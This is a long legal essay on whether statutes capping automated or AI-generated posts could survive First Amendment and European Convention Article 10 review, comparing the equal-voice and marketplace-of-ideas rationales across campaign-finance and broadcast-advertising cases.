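# Legal grounds for limiting the volume of machine-generated speech: equalizing voices or protecting the marketplace of ideas

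## Limits on automated speech and the legal tests they face

Limits on automated speech cap how many posts, messages or comments software may send on behalf of a person or organisation. Platforms can set such limits for their own users, and legislatures can impose them by statute. Statutes raise the harder legal problem because, in the United States and Europe, laws that restrict speech must pass tests that judges developed for people speaking at a human pace.

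Expense and labour once limited the volume of speech in much the way a statutory cap would now. A pamphleteer paid a printer for every sheet, and a campaign that wanted to write to a million voters bought a million stamps. Someone who needs five minutes to write a comment to a city council can finish 96 in an eight-hour day. New media have gradually removed these limits. Coleman (2026), in *AI & the First Amendment*, a set of slides on the Kentucky legislature's website, credits the printing press with cheaper copies, radio and television with carrying one voice to millions, and the internet with letting anyone publish. People still had to compose what they published, but language models have removed most of that labour, and a program can now turn one line of instruction into 10,000 comments, each worded differently. Coleman counts this as a gain, since AI is one more tool for expression.

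Bulk automation is older than language models. Tam (2025), in *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves*, reports that Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, when the numbers came from simple scripts rather than fluent text. The figure gives little indication of how many posts from these accounts people read. Tam wants a legal limit on volume but concedes that it is unclear how large a problem the accounts cause.

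### Terms

Automated speech is text, sound, images or video that software produces or sends out without a person composing or approving each item. A weather office's feed that posts storm alerts straight from its instruments is automated speech, and so are the 10,000 comments above. A journalist who has a chatbot tidy a paragraph, then reads the result and posts it, has not produced automated speech, because the journalist approved it.

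A bot is a program that posts, messages or browses by itself, or an account that such a program runs. Statutes use the word in other ways. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines a bot as software that retrieves, scans or otherwise accesses a website (Brown, 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). That definition includes crawlers that never post or message. The bill targets bots that pose as human visitors or strain websites, and it does not cover how much a bot posts.

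An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including posting and messaging, toward a goal a user has set. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, gives the hypothetical example of a principal who tells an agent to bring down every politician who favours regulating AI and lets it choose the targets, words and outlets.

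A rate limit caps how many items one source may send in a given time, such as 50 a day. A quota is a fixed total for a period, such as 2,000 posts for an election campaign, and the holder may use it all in one morning. Amplification means increasing how many people speech reaches, which platforms do mainly through software that recommends posts to users.

### Limits that platforms set and limits that states set

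Private companies already limit how often users can post. X, formerly Twitter, allows an unverified account 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, a limit it says is meant to ease the strain on its systems. The earlier limit was 2,400 posts a day, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*, and users can avoid the new one by paying for a subscription.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government, so a user whom X blocks after 50 posts generally has no constitutional claim against the company, however arbitrary the limit. X does not have to justify in court why it chose 50 posts rather than 500, or why paying users may post more. A state that enacted the same rule would have to justify both choices.

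Platforms also have speech rights against the state. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression. So if a legislature orders a platform to limit its users' posts, both the users and the platform can sue.

European law draws the same line, since Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression from interference "by public authority", but the line is less absolute there. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), states may also have to take positive steps to protect people's expression, provided the burden on the authorities stays proportionate.

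### Four model laws

Legislatures could cap automated speech in quite different ways, and the differences matter to the legal result. Four invented statutes cover the main designs.

- Law A: No person may send more than 50 automated public posts in a day, counted across all large platforms together.
- Law B: No person may send more than a set number of automated messages in a day to people who have not asked to receive them.
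- Law C: During an election campaign, every candidate, party and campaign group receives the same fixed allowance of automated posts, and may not exceed it.
- Law D: Large platforms must slow automated accounts, both in how often these accounts can post and in how fast recommendations spread what they post.

For laws A and D, a large platform is any service, whatever its subject, that is open to public posting and has more than a set number of users.

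Law A takes its number from X but applies it differently. X counts posts per account, so a person with ten accounts may publish 500 original posts a day. It also counts posts that people type by hand. Law A exempts typed posts and counts per person, so someone has to work out which accounts on which services belong to the same person. Americans have a right to speak anonymously, and a cross-platform tally would put pressure on that right even for people who never come near the cap.

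### Two reasons for a cap

Under the equalization rationale, the state may limit some people's speech so that others have a more equal voice. Suppose a landlord uses software to file 1,000 comments on a rent ordinance and 40 tenants file one each. On this rationale, the wrong is that the landlord gained 25 times the voice of all the tenants together by owning better software. American courts have rejected this reason for limiting speech since Buckley v. Valeo, a 1976 Supreme Court case on campaign spending, while European courts accept it in part.

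The marketplace rationale is that the state may limit the volume of speech so that listeners can still find, compare and judge ideas. The name comes from the metaphor of a market in which ideas compete. On this view, the person wronged in the rent case is the council member who has to read 1,040 comments and may never reach the tenants'. Tam argues along these lines that a flood of speech from a few sources impairs listeners' autonomy, and that a limit on volume can protect it without anyone judging whether a post is good or bad.

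The two arguments can support different conclusions about the same statute. If 100,000 residents of a city each had an agent that used its full allowance under law A, every resident would have an equal voice and the city would face five million automated posts a day. That could satisfy a supporter of equal voices, but a supporter of the marketplace rationale would have gained nothing and would do better with law D or a good filter, even if a few speakers still dominated what got through. Law C is purely an equalizing measure. Law B protects recipients, which puts it closer to the marketplace side, though its most straightforward defence is that people are entitled to be left alone.

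### The American tests

The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes how American judges first decide whether a law affects protected expression, then whether it is content-neutral. The second answer largely determines how hard it will be for the state to defend the law.

The Supreme Court defines expression broadly. It has included video games and custom-made websites, and has said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Conduct counts only when it carries enough of a message. Whether the First Amendment protects text that no person composed is unsettled. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay would protect it only where a human being made some expressive contribution to the output. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is protected because the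 public has a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because AI companies make choices in building their models. If the Knight essay's view prevailed completely, much of what laws A to D restrict would need no special justification. A cautious legislature would assume that it won't, since a good deal of automated speech has a person with something to say behind it.

A rule is content-neutral if it applies to speech regardless of subject or message. Laws A and B look content-neutral because an official can count 50 posts without considering what they say. Law C applies only to election campaigning, so an official has to check what a post is about before counting it, and a court would probably call the law content-based. Law D singles out a kind of speaker. Courts review distinctions between speakers more strictly when they threaten to suppress particular ideas, and a challenger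 would have to show that slowing bots poses that threat.

A neutral cap is likely to run into legal trouble through its exemptions. The weather office would hit law A's ceiling before the end of a bad storm, and the natural response is to exempt emergency alerts, then news, then perhaps sports scores. Virginia limited minors to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed to more, but exempted services devoted to news, sports, entertainment and online shopping. The Congressional Research Service reports that the trial court found the law content-based because of those exemptions. Courts disagree about subtler cases. The federal appeals court that covers Florida found a social media law there neutral because its definitions depended on "a form of expression, not a subject matter", and a state could describe automation in the same way. The safer change to law A would be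 to exempt posts to people who chose to follow the account. Storm alerts would then get through without any official reading them, but every popular bot would be exempt too.

American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to content-based laws. The state must show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* recounts how a judge struck down a California law regulating AI-generated election material. The judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that the law reached well beyond fraud and defamation.

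Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. For rules about the time, place or manner of speaking, which is how Tam would classify a limit on volume, judges also ask whether speakers keep ample alternative ways to communicate. Law A's defenders can fairly answer that anyone over the cap can still type posts themselves. The burden on speech is harder to defend, because law A blocks the fifty-first post whether it is spam or a flood warning. A challenger can have the whole statute struck down by showing that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones.

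Law D also brings the platforms into the case. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled that a platform's blocking of speech is protected expression but its recommending of speech is not. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling as badly wrong. If other courts followed it, platforms would have a weaker objection to the part of law D that governs recommendations. However, the ruling comes from only one trial court, and the people behind the slowed accounts would keep whatever claims they have.

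As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling by an American or European court on a general cap like law A. The Congressional Research Service sorts the contested state platform laws into four groups (minors' access, particular content, platform design and disclosure), and none of these groups is a cap on how much everyone may post.

The closest case concerns the Facebook page of the city of Poway, California. The city used a Meta tool that hides comments from suspected bots, and it hid comments by a critic named Jalisi. According to Goldman (2026), *City Government Can Use Facebook's Anti-Bot Tool*, the tool flagged Jalisi's account because it had no profile picture, one friend and no posts of its own. In October 2026 a federal judge found the filter content-neutral. The city had a substantial interest in two-way communication with its residents, and on the early record it had no other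 way to keep bots from flooding the page. The judge added that bots are not human beings with First Amendment rights. But because Jalisi was a person, the city had to restore the comments within 24 hours.

That helps a state defending law D more than one defending law A. The judge accepted flooding as a real problem and an imperfect filter as an answer, but the filter covered only one government-run page and left Jalisi free to post anywhere else. The mistake also matters for all four laws, because each depends on telling automated speech from human speech, and here a crude proxy blocked a real critic of the government using it. Goldman points out that anyone who now knows the criteria can easily get around them.

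### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, applies a single test, proportionality, with varying strictness. It doesn't first sort laws into content-based and content-neutral.

The court first asks whether a measure interferes with expression, and the threshold is low. Article 10 covers "everyone", including companies, and the court has treated even clicking a "Like" button as expression. Any "formality, condition, restriction or penalty" can count as interference, so a daily cap on posts almost certainly would.

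The interference must then be prescribed by law, meaning that people can find the rule and foresee its penalties. Law A would need a workable definition of an automated post. Someone who lets an agent draft 60 replies and skims them before sending should be able to tell in advance whether those replies count as automated.

Next, the state must pursue one of the aims listed in Article 10, which include national security, public safety, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, and protecting the reputation or rights of others. The list does not name equal voice or usable public debate. A government defending any of the four laws would most naturally argue that both aims protect the rights of others, such as the right to receive information, which Article 10 also guarantees.

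The final question, which decides most cases, is whether the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2023), a project that tracks free-speech rulings, divides this into whether there was a pressing social need, how severe the sanction was, and whether the state gave relevant and sufficient reasons. The state has to establish the need convincingly. Because the severity of the sanction counts, drafters have some room that the American tests don't obviously offer. A version of law A that held the fifty-first post until the next morning would be much easier to defend than one that fined the sender.

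The court leaves each state some room for choice, called the margin of appreciation. This margin is wider for entertainment than for debate on matters of public interest, and the court gives political expression heightened protection. Law C therefore restricts the kind of speech that the court protects most strongly, but it also aims at fairness between election campaigners, and European judges have been far more receptive to that aim than American judges.

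## The American rule against equalizing voices

American judges have often heard arguments for fairness between campaigners, almost always in cases about money. Congress capped election spending in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and within two years the Supreme Court struck down the main caps. These cases are the closest guide to how American courts would treat an attempt to equalize automated speech, because a cap on dollars and a cap on posts both limit how much people can say.

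### The case for equality

Two justices defended spending caps on equality grounds in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the challenge to the 1974 law. Byron White would have kept every cap. He thought Congress could legitimately decide that "elections are not to turn on the difference in the amounts of money" candidates have, as long as the caps were not plainly too low. He also denied that limiting money is the same as limiting speech. He argued that taxes, union wages and antitrust law take money from newspapers that could have gone into reporting, and that nobody thinks them unconstitutional for that reason.

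Thurgood Marshall dissented only on the limit on what candidates could spend from their own fortunes. He wanted to protect "the reality and appearance of equal access to the political arena". A rich candidate can spend early, look like a serious contender and raise more money as a result, and a poorer rival may never catch up. Marshall cited figures from the seven largest states in 1970, where 11 of the 15 major Senate candidates were millionaires and the other four lost.

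The federal appeals judge J. Skelly Wright soon took up White's point that money is not speech in *Politics and the Constitution*. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the state may sometimes have to quiet some speakers so that the public can hear others. He cared mainly about the audience, so part of his argument belongs with the marketplace rationale. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put more weight on speakers. He argued that citizens take part in political contests as well as judge them, and that people who cannot afford an audience are not equal participants. In *Plutocrats United* (2016), the election-law scholar Richard Hasen turned the idea into a programme that combines campaign vouchers for every voter with a high limit on each person's spending.

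The equality side won once, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The Chamber, a business group with more than 8,000 members, wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for the state legislature. Michigan made it a felony to pay for this from the group's general treasury, though the group could use a separate fund of money donated specifically for politics. The Court upheld the law by 6 votes to 3. Justice Marshall, now writing for the majority, reasoned that states give corporations advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life, which help them build up wealth with "little or no correlation" to public support for their political ideas. He argued that spending this wealth on elections could distort the results, and the state's interest in preventing this is called the antidistortion interest. Marshall insisted that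 Michigan was not trying to equalize anyone's influence and only wanted political spending to reflect real support.

Marshall's argument about corporate money also fits automated speech quite well, since the landlord with 1,000 software-written comments may have no supporters. But Marshall stressed that the state had created the corporations' advantage, and the state does not supply the landlord's language model. A legislature would have to find the unfairness elsewhere, perhaps in the council member's inference that a long list of comments reflects many supporters. That complaint is closer to one about deception than one about equality.

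### From Buckley to Cruz

The 1974 law barred individuals and groups from spending more than $1,000 a year on independent advocacy for or against a candidate, at a time when a full-page advertisement in one big-city newspaper cost $6,971.04. It also capped how much candidates could spend from their own money and how much each campaign could spend in total. The plaintiffs who challenged the law included a sitting senator, the Libertarian Party and the New York Civil Liberties Union.

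In Buckley, the Supreme Court struck down caps on independent spending, total campaign spending and candidates' spending from their personal fortunes. It wrote that restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". The vote was 7 to 1 on the first two caps, with White dissenting, and 6 to 2 on the third, where Marshall joined him. One justice did not take part.

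The majority also doubted that equal caps would produce equal contests. A candidate who spends little of his own money can still outspend a rival by raising more, and an identical cap on both campaigns may hurt the candidate voters have never heard of. A cap on posts would have the same effect. If 90 percent of voters recognise a senator and 10 percent recognise her challenger, and each may send 2,000 posts, the challenger has to use most of his to introduce himself.

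In First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Massachusetts could not bar corporations from spending on referendums that did not materially affect their business. The bank wanted to campaign against a proposed graduated income tax. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion left voters to weigh the arguments and their sources. He added that the state's fear of corporations drowning out other views would merit consideration if there were evidence that their advocacy threatened imminently to undermine democratic processes, but Massachusetts had no such evidence. The remark is useful to anyone who wants to defend a cap on automated speech with data, though later rulings have left it little force for election spending.

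Congress then tried a gentler method, letting a House candidate collect donations at three times the usual limit if the opponent spent more than $350,000 of personal money. The Supreme Court struck this down 5 to 4 in Davis v. FEC (2008). Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in the majority opinion that some candidates are rich, some are celebrities and some have a famous family name, so a legislature that sets out to level the contest has to decide which of these strengths may count. A legislature that limited machine-generated speech to equalize voices would have to make the same decision about skill with software.

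In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the antidistortion interest, again by 5 votes to 4. A nonprofit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to distribute and advertise it during the 2008 primaries, when federal law made such broadcasts by corporations a felony. Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion overruled Austin. Kennedy wrote that if wealth without matching public support were a reason to limit speech, Congress could limit newspapers, since media companies are rich corporations too. He also noted that most corporations are small, citing the US Chamber of Commerce, where 96 percent of the three million members had fewer than 100 employees. According to a summary on the legal information site Justia, Kennedy was not persuaded that corporations would corrupt the marketplace of ideas by flooding it.

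John Paul Stevens, in dissent, denied that the antidistortion rationale was really about equalizing voices. He called corporate advertising "speech by proxy" and said that limiting it leaves every human being free to speak. He thought the majority's view would make sense if people had "infinite free time to listen to and contemplate every last bit of speech". Since they don't, he argued, a corporation that buys up the best broadcasting slots before an election can reduce the range of views that an average voter hears. The present argument for capping bots is nearly the same, with comment sections in place of broadcasting slots.

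Arizona tried to add speech instead of restricting it. Under the law challenged in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), candidates who accepted public money got an initial grant, then more once the combined spending of a privately financed opponent and independent groups passed a set level. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a dollar-for-dollar match of up to $64,437 in state funds per candidate. Writing for a 5 to 4 majority, John Roberts objected that privately financed candidates who spoke more triggered payments to their rivals, and he found no compelling interest in equalizing candidates' resources.

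Verdict's *Who Could Oppose a Level Playing Field* (2011), a legal commentary, describes the disagreement as narrow. The dissenters defended the scheme as a measure against corruption, not as a way to pursue equality for its own sake. They accepted some incidental levelling because it helped poorer candidates without taking anything from richer ones. After this ruling, a state could not safely give a campaign free promoted posts each time a rival's bots passed a threshold.

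Two further cases narrowed the reasons a legislature may give for restricting campaign finance. McCutcheon v. FEC (2014) struck down, 5 to 4, the limit on a donor's total contributions, then $123,200 over two years. The controlling opinion recognised only one legitimate reason for such restrictions, preventing the exchange of money for official acts or the appearance of it. FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate (2022) struck down, 6 to 3, a federal law that let campaigns use no more than $250,000 in post-election donations to repay a candidate's loans. Cruz had lent his campaign $260,000 so that he could challenge the limit. The Court repeated that Congress may not act to reduce the amount of money in politics or to level the electoral field.

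### NRSC v. FEC

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) is the latest and broadest statement of the rule. Federal law capped what a party could spend in consultation with its candidates. The cap for a House race was between $65,300 and $130,600. The Court had upheld these caps in 2001. By 2026 the government agreed with the challengers, so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend the law. On 30 June they struck it down by 6 votes to 3. According to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes down campaign finance restrictions* (2026), Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed the other three.

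Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion considered the possible reasons for the caps, starting with Congress's 1974 aim of cutting wasteful and excessive campaign spending. He called that aim flatly impermissible. "Congress may not dictate how much political speech is too much", he wrote, and it also may not level the playing field or change the relative influence of particular groups. He then quoted Buckley's "wholly foreign" sentence.

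The prohibition on levelling speakers is separate from the prohibition on government deciding how much speech is too much. The second would apply even if all speakers were equal, so it could also block a state that wants to reduce volume for the sake of listeners. Its weight is somewhat doubtful, because nobody in the case defended the 1974 aim and Kavanaugh dealt with it in a paragraph. However, the Court had said much the same in Buckley, where it denied government the power to find political spending "wasteful, excessive, or unwise".

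Elena Kagan's dissent argued that donors would now use parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates, not that speakers should have an equal voice. She calculated that one donor could route $551,300 to a campaign that may accept only $7,000 directly. Kavanaugh did care about relative strength. He noted that outside political committees raised more than $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle against $2.7 billion for the parties, and complained that the old ruling had given the committees an unfair advantage. The majority thus accepted an imbalance between speakers as a reason to lift a restriction, though it has never accepted one as a reason to impose a restriction.

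### Why the justices hold to the rule

One reason for the rule is distrust of government, since legislators write election law and have an interest in who wins. Levelling also requires judgments, like those Alito described in Davis, that the Constitution leaves to voters. White thought this suspicion misplaced, since members of Congress knew more about the influence of money than judges did. Stevens asked for evidence, and observed in Citizens United that incumbents had won re-election comfortably before the restrictions existed, which makes it hard to explain the restrictions as an attempt to protect them. His reply is fair for that law, but a cap on automated posts would need its own evidence, because incumbents already have name recognition and press coverage, and a challenger with no staff may gain the most from cheap software.

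In Buckley the justices also reasoned that a spending cap reduces the quantity of expression, because it limits the number of issues a speaker can discuss, the depth of the discussion and the size of the audience. A footnote compared unlimited speech under a spending ceiling to the freedom to drive as far as one likes on a single tank of petrol. Defenders of the law had compared dollars to the decibels of a sound truck, which cities may limit. The justices answered that a decibel limit controls how the truck is used but not how much, while the spending caps cut the amount of communication itself. A quota on posts would also cut the amount of communication, so this reasoning counts against it.

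The remaining reason is confidence that listeners can judge what is true, so the state doesn't need to limit the arguments that reach them. Bellotti and Citizens United both rely on this. Machine-generated volume puts the most strain on this reason, because voters can only judge the arguments they get to. Justice Stevens made that objection about television in 2010, when the scarcity and price of good slots still somewhat limited how many ads could run.

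### What survives

In Citizens United, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring the group to name itself in its advertisements and report its spending above $10,000 a year. Courts apply a milder test to disclosure rules than strict scrutiny, requiring a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest. The majority reasoned that disclosure "impose[s] no ceiling" on speech. A state could therefore try to make campaigns identify automated posts and who is behind them. A rule limited to elections would be easier to defend than one covering everybody all year, because the interest the justices accepted was in voters knowing who is talking about a candidate.

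Limits on contributions also stand, because a gift of money to a candidate carries a risk of bribery and expresses little beyond support. The Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the NRSC majority relied on those limits, along with disclosure and rules against steering donations through a party. The individual limit, now $3,500 per candidate per election, does little to restrain the volume of machine-generated speech. If an automated post costs a tenth of a cent, a donor who pays for posts at a candidate's request can buy 3.5 million of them before reaching the limit.

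Public funding is lawful too, and *Buckley* lets Congress condition the money on accepting a spending cap. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* notes that in the 2011 ruling Roberts objected to payments that rose with an opponent's spending, not to public funding itself.

The ban on election spending by foreign nationals also remains. Citizens United left open whether that ban was constitutional. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, then sued for the right to hand out flyers supporting Barack Obama. In Bluman v. FEC (2011), Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote for a three-judge court that the government may exclude foreign citizens from the activities of American self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without an opinion.

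Under Bluman, Congress can forbid a foreign government's bot network to campaign for a candidate, regardless of how many posts it sends. The ruling did not extend to foreigners' speech about issues, which makes up much of what such networks post. Nor does it cover an American's bot on the ground that software is not a member of the political community, because the judges looked at who was spending the money, which in that case would be an American.

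### Whether the rule reaches machines

One argument for applying the rule to machine-generated speech is that the quantity of speech is itself expression, whatever tool produces it. Suppose one campaign's agent answers 40,000 voters' questions while another campaign's three staff members answer 600. The first covers more issues in more depth for more people, and a cap on automated replies would reduce all three. In Buckley, the justices refused to reduce protection for speech on the ground that it depends on money, and it is hard to see why dependence on software should justify less protection. In Citizens United, Kennedy treated rapid technological change as a reason against restricting particular media or speakers, and gave the example of a blog post that the law would have banned.

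The opposing argument starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's explanation in Buckley that spending caps reduce speech because nearly every way of reaching the public costs money, including the paper and printing for the humblest leaflet. Software has removed most of the cost of composing a message, so perhaps the law should no longer protect the quantity of speech.

The argument fails in that form. The justices relied on the cost of communicating only to show that a limit on spending restricts speech, and a cap on posts restricts speech directly. Cheap posting even weakens White's dissent as a model for defenders of a cap. He could reply that Congress had limited money and not words, but a state that limits the number of posts cannot make that reply.

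A better version of the argument starts from the justices' assumption that more spending buys more issues, more depth or a larger audience. Ten thousand rewordings of one paragraph add no issues or depth, and if they all go to the same council member, they add no audience. The justices also assumed that, with limits on donations in place, a campaign's funds would normally vary "with the size and intensity of the candidate's support", much as its number of volunteers does. Automated volume need not vary with support. A state therefore has a real argument that machine flooding is different from heavy campaign spending.

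The argument that the volume of machine-generated speech doesn't reflect public support would still have to get past Citizens United, where the majority called the lack of a link between money and public support irrelevant. A judge could limit that holding to money, but nothing in the current majority's opinions suggests much interest in doing so.

Writing is now cheap, but reaching people still costs money because attention is scarce. Campaigns pay for it through television, promoted posts and subscriptions such as X's. A cap on automated posts would barely affect a campaign with a television budget, but it would take a cheap tool from a poorer rival. Someone who shares Marshall's concern about the rich candidate's head start therefore has reason to hesitate over law A.

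The rule probably covers automated speech that people are responsible for when the state's purpose is to balance their influence. The falling cost of producing such speech helps a state justify limits mainly when the limits have a different purpose, such as keeping a public comment process readable.

### The four model laws

Law B, on unrequested messages, is least at risk under this rule because protecting recipients does not require comparing one sender's influence with another's. Its sponsors could undermine that defense by saying publicly that they want to stop large campaigns from sending more messages than small ones.

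The same danger is greater for law A. The 1974 spending caps did not single out any idea, but the justices still struck them down after looking at what Congress was trying to achieve. If the legislative record for a limit of 50 automated posts is full of speeches about giving ordinary residents an equal voice, a court can treat the law as an equalizing measure and reject it without further analysis. A record about overloaded readers avoids the "wholly foreign" sentence but conflicts with Kavanaugh's sentence about how much speech is too much. The state would answer that he was discussing campaign spending, whereas law A also covers sports scores and weather, but that answer is weakest for the political posts that legislators are likely to worry about most.

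If law D aims to let human users be heard over bots, it comes close to doing what Buckley forbids, because it reduces the voice of the bots' principals to raise that of others. Kennedy also wrote in Citizens United that government may commit a constitutional wrong by identifying preferred speakers, and the majority in Moody v. NetChoice rejected a state's attempt to rebalance the mix of views on platforms. The state would have a stronger case if the law's purpose concerned listeners, and the legal scholar Erin Miller has argued for limits on amplification along those lines.

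Law C would almost certainly fail, because its equal allowance works like the spending cap struck down in Buckley, except that it limits the volume of speech instead of the money spent on it. Preventing corruption cannot justify the law, because candidates who post on their own behalf are not giving anyone a gift. In Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law with a related aim, a British ban on political advertising on television and radio.

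Courts could uphold a voluntary allowance. A state may offer candidates a fixed grant if they agree to the allowance, and it may require them to report how many automated posts they send. Under the Arizona ruling, the state could not raise the grant when a rival's bots exceeded the allowance, so the candidates with the best software would have little reason to sign up.

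## The European case for equality of voice

European legislators may openly aim to give candidates a more equal voice. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that aim in 1998, 22 years after the US Supreme Court had called it foreign to the First Amendment. The British government still lost the 1998 case because its law went too far, and the Swiss and Norwegian governments later lost cases about television advertising. In 2013 the court upheld a British law by a single vote. European judges therefore argue mostly about how legislators pursue the aim. All of these cases concerned money or television rather than software.

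### A £5 limit

Phyllis Bowman ran the Society for the Protection of the Unborn Child, a British anti-abortion group with about 50,000 members. Before the 1992 general election she had 1.5 million leaflets distributed, including 25,000 in Halifax that described how three candidates would vote on abortion and embryo research. British law made it a crime for anyone outside a candidate's campaign to spend more than £5 on publications meant to help or harm that candidate. Prosecutors charged her, and the judge directed her acquittal only because they had issued the summons too late.

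In *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case, the government argued that the spending limit kept contests fair. Candidates could spend only about £8,300 each, so answering a wealthy group's leaflets would use up money they could not legally replace. The judges agreed that the limit was meant to help secure equality between candidates. They classed this as protecting the "rights of others", one of the aims listed in Article 10, and included both the candidates and the voters of Halifax among those protected.

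The judges also thought that free speech and free elections, which usually support each other, could conflict near a vote, and that a state could then impose restrictions that would not normally be acceptable.

The court found the law disproportionate, by 14 votes to 6. The £5 limit was in practice a total barrier to Bowman's leaflets during the four to six weeks when voters were making up their minds. The government suggested that she could have started a newspaper or stood for election herself, but standing required a £500 deposit, which she would probably have lost. Meanwhile, newspapers could back any candidate, and parties could advertise nationally without limit.

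Three of the dissenting judges explained that a limit on candidates needs a matching limit on outsiders, because otherwise a hostile group can publish more than the candidates can afford to answer. Similarly, a candidate limited to 2,000 automated posts could not keep up with a campaign group that had no limit, which is why law C covers both.

Parliament raised the £5 limit to £500 in 2000, and it stood at £700 by the 2024 general election.

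### Television advertising

Many European countries ban paid political advertising on television to keep rich groups from buying airtime on the most powerful medium. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights considered the Swiss ban in VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland. An animal-protection association had made a commercial that showed pigs in a forest and pigs in crowded pens, compared the pens to concentration camps and urged viewers to eat less meat. The company that sold advertising on Swiss national television rejected the commercial as political.

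The Swiss government said that the ban protected public opinion from powerful financial groups and gave different forces in society a degree of equal opportunity. The judges accepted this aim as legitimate. It is broader than the aim in Bowman because it covers everyone who takes part in public debate and applies all year. But nobody had suggested that the association was a powerful financial group, and it had no other way to reach the whole Swiss public. The judges also thought that a ban limited to television and radio could not be meeting a very pressing need. The ruling was unanimous, according to IRIS's *Case of VGT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), a summary in a legal newsletter.

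Two years later, in Murphy v. Ireland, the court upheld an Irish ban on religious advertising on radio and television. It accepted that religion was so divisive in Ireland that officials could not fairly judge advertisements one at a time. Governments have relied on the case since, though it had little to do with equality, because it shows that a blanket ban can be lawful when case-by-case decisions would be arbitrary.

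Norway made the equality argument before the European Court of Human Rights in *TV Vest AS & Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway*, decided in December 2008. Regulators had fined a television station for showing advertisements for the small Pensioners Party before the 2003 local elections. The court found Norway's reasons relevant, including its wish for a level playing field, but unanimously held that they did not justify the fine. The Pensioners Party was the kind of group that the ban on televised political advertising was supposed to protect. News programmes covered the large parties heavily and hardly mentioned the Pensioners Party, so buying airtime was its only way onto television.

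The ruling also reports a survey of 30 European countries. Thirteen banned paid political advertising in broadcasting, ten allowed it, and eleven gave parties free airtime at elections, five of which also banned paid political advertising. The judges took this lack of agreement as a reason to give states somewhat more room than usual to restrict political speech. One of them, Sverre Erik Jebens, wrote separately that he saw nothing wrong with banning paid political advertisements if parties had reasonable access to the media in other ways.

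### Nine votes to eight

Britain did give parties free airtime, and it won its case over its ban on broadcast political advertising. In 2005 the campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to broadcast a 20-second advertisement showing a girl in chains and then a chimpanzee in a cage. The body that cleared advertisements for broadcast refused it because the group's objectives were mainly political. The ban covered advertisements by political bodies on any subject, applied all year and had no exceptions.

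The House of Lords had already upheld the ban before the case reached Strasbourg. Lord Bingham, who gave the lead judgment, feared that the public might come to accept a view "by dint of constant repetition" and not because its supporters had won the argument. He was thinking of well-funded groups that could pay to run the same advertisement many times, but the worry applies at least as well to software that can restate a claim 10,000 times for a few pounds.

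In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio by 9 votes to 8. The majority weighed the organization's right to speak against the government's wish to protect debate from "powerful financial groups with advantageous access to influential media". It found that such groups could gain advantages through paid advertising and so reduce the range of views in public debate.

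The majority looked mainly at the reasons for the general rule and at how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined them. Expert bodies had reviewed the ban repeatedly since 1998, and Parliament had passed it without a dissenting vote. The stronger the general reasons, the judges said, the less weight they would give to hardship in a particular case. Under American strict scrutiny, the outcome depends on whether the legislature could have chosen a less restrictive rule, but the majority said that this was not the central question.

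In the British case, the judges counted it in the ban's favour that it covered only paid political advertising on radio and television, though in the Swiss case the court had taken the same limit as a sign that the need was not urgent. The judges in the British case also accepted that a less restrictive rule could fail in practice. If Britain had capped each group's spending on advertisements, a wealthy backer could have set up many similar groups and combined their allowances.

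The group objected that it made no sense to regulate television but not the internet. The majority replied that television and radio have an immediate effect in people's homes, while internet users choose what they look at, so online information lacks the same "synchronicity or impact". It saw no evidence that influence in Britain had shifted far enough from broadcasting to the internet to undermine special rules for broadcasters. It also relied on the group's ability to publish the advertisement online, on social media and in print.

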